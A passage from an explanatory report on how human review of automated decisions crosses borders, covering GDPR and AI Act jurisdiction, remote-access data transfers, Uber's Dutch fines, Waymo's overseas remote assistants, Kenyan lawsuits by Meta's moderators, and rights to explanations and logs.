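| Which market the company serves | California privacy regulations | They cover residents of California if the platform does enough business there |
| Where someone uses the output | AI Act, Article 2 | The American developer has duties because the platform uses its score in the EU |
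| Where the reviewer works | Philippine labour law | The contractor must follow Philippine rules on pay and dismissal |

An establishment is a stable presence, and a small office can be enough. A company without an establishment in the EU still falls under the GDPR if it offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour there. Recording a courier's route through Paris is clearly monitoring.

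The establishment link can also protect people far from Europe. Guidelines from EU regulators give the example of a French company whose car-sharing app serves only Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia. The GDPR covers its customers because the company handles their data in France. By the same reasoning, if the Irish platform itself decides to close the Los Angeles courier's account, she has GDPR rights and could complain to the Irish regulator. California's own rules give her very little in December 2026.

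Many global companies avoid this result by having a separate American company sign the contracts and make the decisions for American workers. If staff in Ireland still set the threshold and ran the queue, a lawyer could argue that the American company wasn't really making the decisions.

The AI Act covers developers that sell systems in the EU and deployers established there. It also covers developers and deployers elsewhere if the system's output "is used in the Union". Without that rule, a company could avoid the Act by keeping the software abroad and importing only the results. If the developer runs its model on a server in Oregon and sends the platform only the number 0.86, the Act still covers the developer when the platform uses that number to close an account in Paris. However, the Act's duties for high-risk systems start only in December 2027.

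Human review makes it less clear where someone uses an output. Suppose a reviewer in Manila reads a courier's score, a rule written in Ireland determines what follows, and the courier loses her work in Paris. It is sensible to determine the place of use from the decision and its effect, because otherwise a company could avoid the Act by placing its reviewers outside the EU.

The Act is harder to apply in the reverse case, where an American platform with no European business sends its flags about couriers in Denver to a contractor in Kraków. Reviewers use the output in Poland, so on a literal reading the Act covers an American company's decision about an American worker. A recital refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", but this does not settle the question, and no court has ruled on it. The GDPR is clearer. The Polish contractor must meet the duties of a "processor" (a company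 that handles data on another's behalf), but hiring it does not by itself bring the American platform under the GDPR.

### When a reviewer's screen exports data

The courier's file may never leave a server in Dublin, but a reviewer in Manila can read it. The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). According to the regulators' guidelines, remote access is a transfer under three conditions:

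- the GDPR covers the exporting company's use of the data
- that company sends the data to another organisation or makes it available to that organisation
- the other organisation is in a country outside the area

The platform's arrangement with its Manila contractor meets all three. If the platform replaced the contractor with its own Philippine subsidiary, access would still be a transfer, because a subsidiary is a separate company. If one of the platform's Irish employees opened the file from a hotel in Manila, there would be no transfer, because the employee is part of the same organisation, but the platform would still have to keep the data secure. Whether access counts as a transfer therefore depends on who employs the person viewing the data as well as where that person is.

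A company can transfer data freely to a country whose protection the European Commission has found adequate. The Commission has made no such finding for the Philippines, so the platform would normally use standard contractual clauses, a set of terms that the Commission drafted. Under these clauses, the contractor promises to protect the data, and the platform must check that Philippine law would not prevent the contractor from doing so.

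The courier can enforce many of these clauses against the contractor although she never signs them, and she can sue in the EU country where she lives. If the contractor leaked the map of her routes, she could bring a claim in France. The clauses do much less to ensure the quality of the review, so a contractor could keep her file secure and still close her account after looking at it for ten seconds.

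In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €290 million for sending European drivers' data to the United States without adequate protection. Uber called the decision flawed (Corder, 2024, *Uber slapped with $324 million fine for sharing drivers' personal details*). The case did not concern reviewers, but the risk of a similar fine might lead companies to show their foreign reviewers as little personal data as possible.

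Hiding the courier's name and home address from the reviewer would be a good precaution, but hiding the restaurant's handover times would remove the evidence that she is honest. The GDPR's principle of data minimisation allows a company to use the data it needs for its purpose, and a reviewer needs those times to decide the case fairly. The platform therefore cannot use the principle to justify withholding them.

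Britain has similar transfer rules. The United States has no general equivalent, although federal rules restrict the sale or transfer of bulk sensitive data to a few countries, including China.

### How 171 complaints became one fine

Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, a company that operates in several EU countries has one lead regulator, normally the one in the country of its main EU establishment. People can still complain to their own regulator, which takes part in the case. For the delivery platform the lead regulator would be Irish, and for Uber it is Dutch.

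The 171 French drivers' complaint against Uber took this route. The French regulator, the CNIL, reports that the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, the human rights association representing the drivers, submitted the complaint in 2020 and added to it in 2021. The Dutch authority then examined Uber's conduct from 2018 to 2022.

The same association's complaint also led to the €290 million transfer fine. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that the case involved 172 drivers and that the Dutch investigation began in April 2021.

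Before a lead authority can issue a decision, it must send a draft to the other regulators concerned. They have four weeks to object, and if they cannot agree with the lead authority, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute. The Dutch authority made its decision on Uber on 17 August 2026, according to Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026), and confirmed it four days later.

The authority penalised Uber for making solely automated decisions and for not telling drivers enough about them. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first and that Uber had deactivated drivers without warning, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

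Uber's fine was €824,990,000, or about $966 million. For violations of this kind, the GDPR allows a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. Uber's revenue in 2025 was about $52 billion, so the maximum was about $2.1 billion, and the fine was a little under half of that. *Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the only larger GDPR fine is the €1.2 billion that Meta received from the Irish regulator.

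Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it strongly disagreed with the decision. It added that people now take part in decisions about drivers and that drivers can appeal, according to *У Нідерландах Uber оштрафували на €825 мільйонів за порушення прав водіїв* (2026) on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. The European Data Protection Board reports that Uber has ended the violations and appealed, and that no court has given a final decision. Uber's three earlier Dutch fines also remained unresolved in August (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*).

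The one-stop shop gave the French drivers advantages they could hardly have obtained alone. They complained in their own country, through an association, and did not need a Dutch lawyer. A regulator with power over Uber's European head office then gathered the evidence and fined both the Dutch company and its American parent. The size of the whole group determined the maximum penalty.

But the decision came about six years after the complaint and four years after the period it covers. A driver whose account Uber's software suspended in 2018 waited eight years for a regulator to find the practice unlawful. Three of the drivers who sued Uber in Amsterdam got a faster result, winning on appeal by April 2023, but their case helped only them, while the regulator examined the system itself.

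The drivers also receive none of the fine, which will go to the Dutch treasury if it is upheld on appeal. Drivers who lost income must claim compensation separately, although the regulator's findings should make the breach easier to prove.

Britain left the one-stop shop at the end of 2020, so a London driver with the same complaint must go to the British regulator, which would run its own investigation. A company with no establishment in the EU cannot use the one-stop shop, and each national regulator can pursue it separately. Companies therefore have a reason to open an EU office, and they have some choice of lead authority because it depends on where they put that office.

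### Deadlines from 2027

The EU has adopted procedural rules, Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, to speed up these cases. The regulation entered into force on 1 January 2026 and applies from 2 April 2027, too late for the Uber investigation. It sets common requirements for complaints, so that one regulator does not reject a complaint that another would accept. It also gives the complainant and the company a right to be heard.

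The lead authority will normally have 15 months to send the other regulators a draft decision, with an extension of up to 12 months in complex cases. In straightforward cases, the limit will be 12 months. If the 15-month limit had applied from April 2021, when the Dutch authority began its related investigation of Uber's transfers, a draft would have been due by July 2022, or by July 2023 with the full extension.

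This would have been a large improvement, but a deadline for the draft does not limit how long courts take over appeals or give a regulator more investigators. An understaffed authority might meet the deadline by examining less, for example by accepting a company's description of its review team without checking how the team handled individual cases.

### Remote assistants for American cars

A human reviewer in one country can guide a car through traffic in another within seconds. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in American cities. When a car's software cannot determine how to proceed, it can request guidance from a remote assistant, who looks at the scene and responds. In February 2026, Waymo told a Senate hearing that some of these assistants are in the Philippines.

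Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance for autonomous vehicles to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, found that only Waymo had assistants overseas, and that they made up half of its remote assistance staff. Waymo required them to hold a local driving licence but not an American one. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene.

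Waymo argues that its assistants advise and do not drive. The software controls the steering and brakes, and Waymo says the software can reject an assistant's suggestion. On this view, assistants in the Philippines do not need American licences because they are not driving. Advising is different from remote driving, which Tesla told the senator its staff can do at up to ten miles an hour.

Markey's office answers that advice can determine what a car does. It cites an incident, investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board, in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. The car's software was able to reject bad advice but did not do so in this case.

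This is good evidence that advice can cause harm, but weak evidence against using overseas staff, because an assistant in Arizona could also have misread the scene. Markey's office asks whether the assistant held an American licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the images, but does not establish either.

The car's software can reject advice, so it is meant to act as a check on the person giving it, whereas in the courier's case a person checks the machine's output. But the car requests help because its software cannot interpret the scene, so the software will often be unable to recognise a wrong answer. The promised check is more convincing for simple dangers, such as advice to drive into an obstacle that the sensors can detect, than for questions about what a sign or signal means.

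The other objection to using overseas assistants is delay. Waymo reported an average one-way delay of 250 milliseconds for its overseas assistants and 150 milliseconds for those in the United States. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about 1.3 metres in the extra tenth of a second. This hardly matters when the car is stationary, since the assistant needs much longer to understand the scene, but it matters more if the car keeps moving while it waits for an answer.

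Waymo argued that the network affects delay more than physical distance does. Its own figures suggest that distance adds delay, but the other companies' figures partly support Waymo's argument. Motional, which has no overseas assistants, reported that information took 300 milliseconds to travel from the car to the assistant. May Mobility's average was 100 to 140 milliseconds, but its worst case was 500. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. A rule limiting the delay would therefore address the danger more directly than a rule about which country assistants work in.

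The same is true of licences. An American driving test gives some assurance that a person knows the school bus rule, which a foreign test may not cover. But a company could test every assistant on that rule, including those who passed the American test 20 years ago.

Distance has a clearer effect on law enforcement. If a Waymo car injures a child in Texas, American courts can hear a claim against the company because the car, the victim and the company are all in the United States. Arizona could prosecute Rafaela Vasquez because she was in the car in Tempe, but to charge a remote assistant in Manila, prosecutors would need the Philippines to extradite them. An American court also could not simply order that assistant to testify.

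In practice, this leaves the company as the only defendant. That may be fair, since the company chooses the assistants, their training and their screens. But the victim's lawyer may need the assistant's evidence to prove that the screen was at fault.

### The reviewer's own courts

The country where reviewers work can also hold a foreign company to account, and Kenya has gone furthest in testing this. Meta, which owns Facebook, hired a contractor, Sama, to review posts at a centre in Nairobi. Daniel Motaung, a South African who had worked there, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022 over issues including pay, working conditions and inadequate mental health support. Meta replied that it was registered in the United States and Ireland, did no business in Kenya and had never employed him.

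In January 2023 Meta decided to close the centre. More than 180 moderators then sued, alleging that they had been unfairly dismissed and that Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* describes both cases and a third over violence in Ethiopia.

An employment judge sided with the moderators in an interim ruling in June 2023. The judge considered Meta their principal employer, partly because they used Meta's technology and had to meet its performance and accuracy targets, according to DW's *Kenya*. The court also ordered Meta to provide medical and psychological care. Mediation later failed, and in December 2023 the court refused to hold Meta in contempt.

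The June ruling's reasoning would matter to the reviewers in Manila. Their contracts are with the outsourcing company, but the platform chooses their screen and how many flags they must handle. If a court decided who employs them by looking at who controls their work, the platform would be responsible for their working conditions, even though the outsourcing company's name is on their payslips.

Kenya's higher courts have not yet gone that far. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's attempts to end both employment cases (Kenya Law, *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others*, 2024). The three judges held that whether Meta employed the moderators and whether it does business in Kenya were disputed facts, which a court could decide only after a full hearing. Nothias calls the judgment a significant blow to Meta, and it was, because Meta must now defend itself in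 Nairobi. But the judgment did not establish that Meta owes the moderators anything.

The latest ruling came in April 2026, after a postponement that Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026) reported in February. The employment court ordered a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, to be cross-examined on her sworn statement. The moderators say the statement misleadingly denies that Meta was involved in hiring and dismissals and that its moderation system could monitor them. The court also summoned witnesses for Sama and refused the company's request to dismiss Motaung's amended claim, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The parties were still waiting for a hearing date.

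Cross-examination could produce evidence useful far beyond Kenya. A person who loses an account usually cannot find out who set the reviewers' targets or who monitored them. Because the reviewers sued, a Meta official may now have to answer such questions in public. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni) reports that another 30 former moderators have since sued for 3.6 billion shillings. *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026) reports that the court records in a case by 30 former workers include internal emails and confidentiality agreements.

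The Ethiopian case goes further because its plaintiffs were not reviewers. Abrham Meareg's father, a chemistry professor, was shot dead in November 2021 after Facebook posts accused him of links to Tigrayan rebels. Meareg sued Meta in Nairobi in December 2022, together with another Ethiopian and a Kenyan human rights group, alleging that its algorithms amplified hateful posts. Meta argued that Facebook's terms of service required the plaintiffs to sue in the United States.

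In April 2025, Kenya's High Court held that it had jurisdiction because Facebook's content was under review at a centre in Nairobi when the petitioners filed their case (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). The reviewers' presence in Kenya thus allowed people from another country to sue an American company there. The case was due back in court on 12 November 2026 for argument over whether the petitioners could add new evidence.

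A Paris courier could try the same argument in Manila, but Philippine courts do not have to follow Kenyan ones, and she has better options in France. The Kenyan approach would be more useful to someone who cannot safely or effectively sue at home. The second Ethiopian petitioner, Fisseha Tekle, says he cannot return to Ethiopia.

A company can break this link by moving its reviewers, which is easier than moving its head office or its customers. By Meta's account in court, Sama's moderation work ended in March 2023, when the Ethiopian petitioners' case was only three months old. If the petitioners had waited until the summer, they would have needed another ground for jurisdiction.

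The host country's government may also have mixed motives. Gathimba argues that Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs and has effectively taken Meta's side. Those jobs are easy to lose, as when Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Kenya in April 2026 after Meta ended another contract (Nzomo, 2026, in *Kenya*). The timing does not show that Meta ended the contract because of the lawsuits, but a government that wants such work may fear that it did.

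Moderators in Europe have brought similar claims. In September 2026 a Spanish union asked a court in Barcelona to cancel the redundancies of more than 2,000 people who had moderated content for Meta through a Canadian contractor, Telus. The union sued both companies and called the layoffs retaliation against workers who had exercised their rights, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). More than half of those laid off had already taken legal action over alleged pay discrimination based on language and origin. The other unions had agreed to the redundancies, and the court has yet to test the allegations. The case shows that a company can hire reviewers through a contractor without sending the work outside the EU.

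The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan campaign group, wants compensation for the moderators and tighter regulation of outsourcing. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports the group's objection that workers have to pursue a contractor while the company that benefits from their work keeps its distance. A rule making client companies jointly liable for reviewers' conditions would meet this objection, but if only one country adopted it, some of the work would probably move elsewhere. A rule in the client's own country would be harder to escape because it would apply wherever the client hired its reviewers.

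### Does offshoring lower standards or only costs?

Some of the Kenyan moderators said they earned 60,000 shillings a month, or $414, for watching horrific content eight hours a day, according to Newsday. Their account is evidence of low costs and, if true, of harmful working conditions, but not of how often the moderators made mistakes.

Offshoring review to a country with lower wages can even improve it if the company uses the savings to give reviewers more time. Suppose a reviewer costs the platform €8 an hour in Manila and €24 in Dublin, and the platform has €560 a day to spend on 200 flags. In Dublin, that pays for 23 hours and 20 minutes, or seven minutes per flag. In Manila, it pays for 70 hours, or 21 minutes per flag, which leaves time to phone the restaurant and gives the courier a better chance. But the platform could also move the work to Manila, keep the seven-minute limit and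 save about €373 a day, which would not improve the courier's chances.

Location can affect what reviewers know. A reviewer in Manila may not realise that a Paris street closes to traffic on market days. But a company that reviews Ethiopian posts needs reviewers who understand the languages and the conflict more than it needs them close to head office, and it may find more of them in Nairobi than in Dublin. The Ethiopian petitioners' demands include enough moderators with those skills.

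The suspicion that review is poor when companies move it abroad still needs testing, because neither the Kenyan cases nor the Markey inquiry compares the accuracy of reviewers in different countries. Critics could plausibly argue that companies rarely move work abroad to spend more time on it. A contractor who fears losing the client also has little reason to complain about an impossible quota.

The platform could make that comparison by taking old flags for which it has since established the truth, including 800 that were wrong, and assigning them at random to reviewers in Dublin and Manila. Both sites would have the same screen, training and seven-minute limit. Suppose Dublin corrects 200 of its 400 wrong flags and Manila corrects 160 of its 400. The detection rates are 50% and 40%, a gap that would be unlikely to arise by chance. With only 40 wrong flags at each site, the same rates would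 mean 20 corrections against 16, a difference that could easily be luck.

The platform would also have to count how many correct flags each team rejected. It could then repeat the test in Manila with 21 minutes per flag. If Manila's detection rate rose to 60%, offshoring with the longer limit would give couriers better review than Dublin did on the same budget. If the rate stayed at 40%, the platform should look for another cause, such as unfamiliar streets or a quality score that rewards agreement with the model.

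Waymo could run a similar test because half of its assistants are in the Philippines. It could show both groups the same recorded scenes, including some of a school bus with its stop sign extended, and compare their answers and response times. If the overseas group did as well, the remaining objections would concern jobs, wages and law enforcement. If it did worse only on American road signs, better training might be enough. If it did worse on everything, Waymo would have a strong safety reason to move the work to the United States.

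## What must be disclosed about human review, and to whom

Waymo could test its assistants this way, and the delivery platform could test its reviewers, without either company disclosing the results. Whether they should disclose them depends on who is asking. A courier who has lost her account, a reviewer in Manila, a regulator and a member of the public need different facts about the same review, and a company can be open with one of them while telling the others nothing.

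| Audience | What they need to know | What EU law provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | That a machine took part, why the decision went against them, and who reviewed it | Information and access rights in the GDPR, and a right to an explanation in the AI Act | How long the reviewer spent and what the screen showed |
| Reviewer | What the score means, how often it is wrong and in which situations | Training, and instructions from the developer to the deployer, from December 2027 | A direct right to see the instructions or the error rate |
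| Regulator | Logs, instructions, staffing and targets | Power to demand information under the GDPR, and logs under the AI Act from December 2027 | In most systems, any duty to log who the reviewer was |
| Public | How often people intervene, how often they overrule the system, and how often they are right | A database of online platforms' moderation decisions | Anything similar for loans, hiring or benefits |

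### What the courier can ask for

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require a company that makes solely automated decisions to tell people so around the time it obtains their data. It must also explain the likely consequences and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". These notices are general because they go to everyone before anything has gone wrong. Article 15 lets a person ask later for the same information about their own case.

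The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) clarified what counts as meaningful information about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but more than five years later she was still trying to enforce the ruling.

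The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company also cannot refuse to explain because its system is complicated. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

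An expert in the Austrian case had recommended giving her much more, including the formula, the value she received for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. She could have used that list to check whether the company's explanation was true, which is harder to do with the Court's version, although that version is easier to understand.

The Paris courier also has rights under Article 15 that apply whether or not a decision was automated. She can get a copy of her data, including the score of 0.86. The reviewer's notes about her are probably her data too, since the Court held in *Nowak* (2017) that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data. Under a 2023 ruling against the Austrian postal service, she can normally learn which specific organisations received her data, which should include the contractor in Manila.

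In another 2023 case, about the Finnish bank Pankki S, the Court held that a customer could learn when and why staff had consulted his data. He could learn their names only if he needed them to exercise his rights, and even then the employees' rights had to be taken into account. By the same reasoning, the courier could learn that someone opened her file at 14:02 to check for fraud, but not necessarily that the person closed it ten seconds later.

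She may also get her answer too late. The GDPR allows the platform one month to reply, or three in complicated cases. If the platform gives couriers 30 days to appeal, as Uber does in Colorado, she may have to write her appeal before she knows the platform's reasons. The Platform Work Directive requires written reasons no later than the day a closure takes effect, but she can rely on it only once France has put it into national law.

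### Who decides what is a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a fuller explanation would reveal trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data in such cases, but the Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR does not allow this blanket exclusion. A company that wants to protect a secret must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

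This is a good compromise because the company no longer judges its own claim and its competitors learn nothing. But it is slow, and it depends on officials being able to tell whether a formula is valuable or just embarrassing to the company.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already rejected a similar argument from Uber. In the April 2023 judgment that called Uber's human review little more than symbolic, the court also ordered the company to disclose the factors behind drivers' dismissals and their relative weight at an aggregate level, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, published by ADCU, a British drivers' union involved in the case. *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a record by the EU agency Eurofound, confirms that the court did not accept trade secrets as a reason to withhold information relevant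 to explaining the decisions.

In October 2023 the Amsterdam district court found that Uber had not complied in the cases of two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. A penalty of €4,000 a day had reached €584,000 and was still growing. Unlike the regulator's later fine, it was owed to the drivers. ADCU quotes the judge as writing that Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" to avoid giving insight into its business and revenue model.

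Uber had disclosed more detail about its human review. But a company can describe its reviewers' procedures at length without revealing anything about the score that determined the result. If Uber's review was symbolic, describing it could not tell the drivers why they had lost their work. They needed to know about the profiling that came before it.

### Explanations of reviewed decisions

The Court of Justice based its right to an explanation on solely automated decisions. A company with conscientious reviewers can therefore argue that it need not explain the score, although the GDPR requires the information "at least" for solely automated decisions, which may allow a wider reading. A courier is still entitled to an explanation if the reviewer simply clicked to approve the decision, but to prove this she needs facts that the platform is withholding.

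Article 86 of the AI Act partly solves this problem. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, it covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system, so adding a reviewer does not remove the right to an explanation. The affected person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the article may have limited practical impact because of the existing GDPR right. This is plausible for fully automated decisions, since Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right. The article could add a great deal for decisions that a person reviews.

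It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists the parts of the Act that the EU has postponed. The list includes the rules that classify systems as high-risk but not Article 86, which has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. A platform could argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027, and a courier could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of uses, which includes ending work contracts.

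Britain has no equivalent of Article 86. It kept the GDPR's notice and access rights, but the information duty in its 2025 reform covers only decisions made solely by machine. British courts may consider the Dun & Bradstreet ruling but do not have to follow it, because it came after Brexit. A London courier who loses her account after a careful human review can get a copy of her data, but she has no clear right to learn how much the score counted in the decision.

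From January 2027, California will require businesses to notify people before using automated decision-making technology on them. The notice must explain the purpose of using the technology, how it works, and people's rights to opt out and to ask for more information. On request, a business must explain the technology's logic and how it used the output in that person's case. These duties resemble the EU's, but California's advance notice is more detailed than many European ones.

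However, a business in California can withhold trade secrets and any information that would weaken its defences against fraud. It does not have to show this material to a court or regulator first, so a platform could easily use the exception to withhold a fraud score. As in Britain, the duties also do not apply if a competent person reviewed the flag. Human review can therefore reduce what the courier is entitled to know, even though it gives her another reason to ask questions.

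### Whether explanations help people contest decisions

Suppose the platform writes to the Paris courier, "If you had been late on three evenings instead of six, your score would have been below the threshold." This counterfactual explanation, the kind that the Court of Justice suggested, is a good way to tell her how to avoid another flag. But it does little to help her show that the closure was wrong, because the delays did happen.

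Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call the first aim recourse and the second contestability. They argue that counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to detect errors in the data or the computation. For example, if the platform's GPS had recorded the wrong times, the letter would correctly describe how the model treats those times without revealing that they were wrong.

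Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, make a similar argument mathematically. A system of this kind flags a person when

*p*(*x*) > *τ*

where *x* is the recorded data, *p*(*x*) the model's estimate (0.86 for the courier) and *τ* the threshold (0.80). Common explanation methods describe how *p* changes when *x* changes. If one of them revealed that longer delays lowered the score, the courier could reasonably suspect an error somewhere near her case, but not necessarily in it. Whether she actually committed fraud is a separate quantity, *y*, and the explanation contains no information about it.

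Freiesleben and colleagues identify better grounds for reversing a decision: the record may contain a false fact, it may omit a fact that outweighs everything else in it, or several models that fit the evidence equally well may disagree about the person. If the developer had trained ten equally accurate models and four of them scored the courier below 0.80, her closure would depend on an arbitrary choice among them. She can ask the restaurant for its handover times, the omitted fact in her case, but she could never discover by herself that the models disagreed.

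The letter can still help her find that fact if it names the six evenings, because she then knows which receipts to request. If it said only "Your account shows signs of fraud", she wouldn't know which ones she needed. An explanation is therefore most useful when it identifies the events behind a decision, even if it contains little about the model.

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Of the 120 that had ended, claimants succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they obtained any evidence about the system, and in one of the 11 where they obtained none. Success included settlements of $50,000 or more and formal findings by regulators.

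Stewart warns that the difference almost certainly reflects which cases people bring and does not show that access caused the success. The measure of access also partly reflects how strong a case already was, because in borderline cases Stewart counted claimants who could make specific, testable claims as having partial access. In six cases against online platforms, the claimants had full access and still lost because Section 230, an American law, shields platforms from liability.

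Stewart proposes letting people test a system with changed data, as do Huang and Grote. The courier could enter the trips without the six late evenings, or with the restaurant's delay subtracted, and see whether the flag disappeared. A dishonest courier could use the same tool to find out how much time he can waste without being flagged. Huang and Grote would limit the number of attempts, and Stewart would have licensed representatives run the tests in high-risk areas. Neither proposal can test the human reviewer's decision. A company can rerun a model with different data, but it cannot put the reviewer back in the position she was in that afternoon, so her reasons are lost unless she recorded them.

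Interviews suggest that people also want help from other people. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people who had rented out their homes to imagine that an Amsterdam system had flagged them for illegal holiday lets. The participants wanted to discuss the information with officials, get support in making their case, and know who was responsible. The city had never used the system, so they were describing what they expected to need.

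In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) designed a tool for social counsellors whose clients face welfare-fraud flags. Its explanations could help counsellors find reasons to object, but human help remained crucial. *Contestability on the Margins* suggests giving such intermediaries more resources and having systems request more information when a case is close to the threshold. If the platform had requested more information at 0.86, the courier could have sent the receipts before losing her account.

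These studies give good reasons to combine explanations with evidence and advice, but they do not measure how many more wrong decisions people would overturn with all three. A trial could randomly give some couriers a standard notice and others the dates, the data and a contact person, then compare how many honest couriers in each group recovered their accounts.

### What the records omit about the reviewer

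Reviewers need information before they decide. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to give the deployer instructions covering the system's accuracy and known risks. In the courier's case, the platform would receive the error rate and have to pass it through the contractor to the reviewer. Her training should include it, but she has no separate right to demand it.

Regulators need records afterwards. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, so that others can identify risks and monitor the system. *Article 26* (European Commission) requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that regulators will also be able to demand logs from developers, but that the EU has postponed both this power and the logging duty.

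Only logs of remote biometric identification must identify the people who verified a result. For the courier's closure, a log could contain the score and the times of the flag and the closure. It would not have to include the reviewer's identity, how long the file was open or whether anyone looked at the map. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can satisfy the recording duty and still fail to support human oversight.

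Six months is also short, given that the Dutch investigation of Uber went back several years. The Act requires the retention period to suit the system's purpose, so a platform whose decisions people may challenge for years should keep its logs longer.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* proposes recording when authority passes between the system and a person, how the person exercised oversight, and who made the final decision. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* similarly recommends that deployers record the reviewer's name and authority, and what triggers an intervention. One company in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) set up a logging system in only about 32 hours of work, but it identified only the client organisation using the software. Identifying individual reviewers would have required technical changes and might have conflicted with the reviewers'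 privacy.

The public gets the most detail about content moderation. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes a post or suspends a user for breaking its content rules must give reasons and state whether it used automation. All but small platforms must also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. Each entry records whether software detected the content and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated.

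"Partially automated" can describe a decision whether the reviewer studied the post for 20 minutes or clicked after ten seconds. The entry has no field for the time spent, the reviewer's training, employer or country, or the result of an appeal. Platforms also classify their own decisions. Researchers can use the database to find out how much platforms say they automate, but not how often reviewers catch errors. It probably would not include the closure of the courier's account, because she lost it over her deliveries and not over anything she posted.

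### Reasons for secrecy

The best argument for withholding details of a fraud system is that people will game it. If the platform announced that it flags couriers after six slow evenings, some would stop at five. This is a good reason not to publish the threshold, but a much weaker reason to refuse a courier the dates of her own late deliveries, which she partly knows already. Facts about the human review are harder to exploit, though a dishonest courier might benefit from knowing that reviewers never call restaurants.

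Reviewers also have a claim to privacy. An angry courier could harass a reviewer whose name appeared in the notice, and publishing individual override rates could expose reviewers to pressure. But the courier mainly needs to know what the reviewer saw and did. The platform can disclose that under a staff number and give the reviewer's name to a regulator.

Confidentiality agreements are harder to defend when they hide working conditions. A reviewer who knows that the quota makes proper checking impossible may be the only person willing to tell a regulator, and an agreement that forbids her to do so protects the company while harming the couriers. EU law protects workers, including contractors' staff, who report breaches of data protection rules, and they cannot sign that protection away. A reviewer in Manila would find it difficult to enforce that protection against a Philippine employer.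 The platform could solve this by including an exception for reports to regulators in its contract with the outsourcing company.

The seven self-driving companies refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars, although the rate contains no personal data and road users could not use it to game the system. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that the public needs the rate to judge how autonomous the cars are. All seven told the senator that their cars could drive safely without remote assistance, but several also said that a car that cannot reach an assistant in time is often designed to pull over. In a city with hundreds of such cars, the rate would help officials estimate how many might stop during a network failure.

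The companies could reply that the rate is commercially sensitive, since investors and competitors would treat it as a measure of progress. The rate could also mislead. Suppose one company's cars request help 20 times per 1,000 miles and receive wrong advice 1% of the time, while another's request help five times and receive wrong advice 8% of the time. The second company's cars look more autonomous, but they receive 0.4 pieces of wrong advice per 1,000 miles, against 0.2 for the first. Ranking companies by requests alone might also encourage them to make their cars request help less often in uncertain situations.

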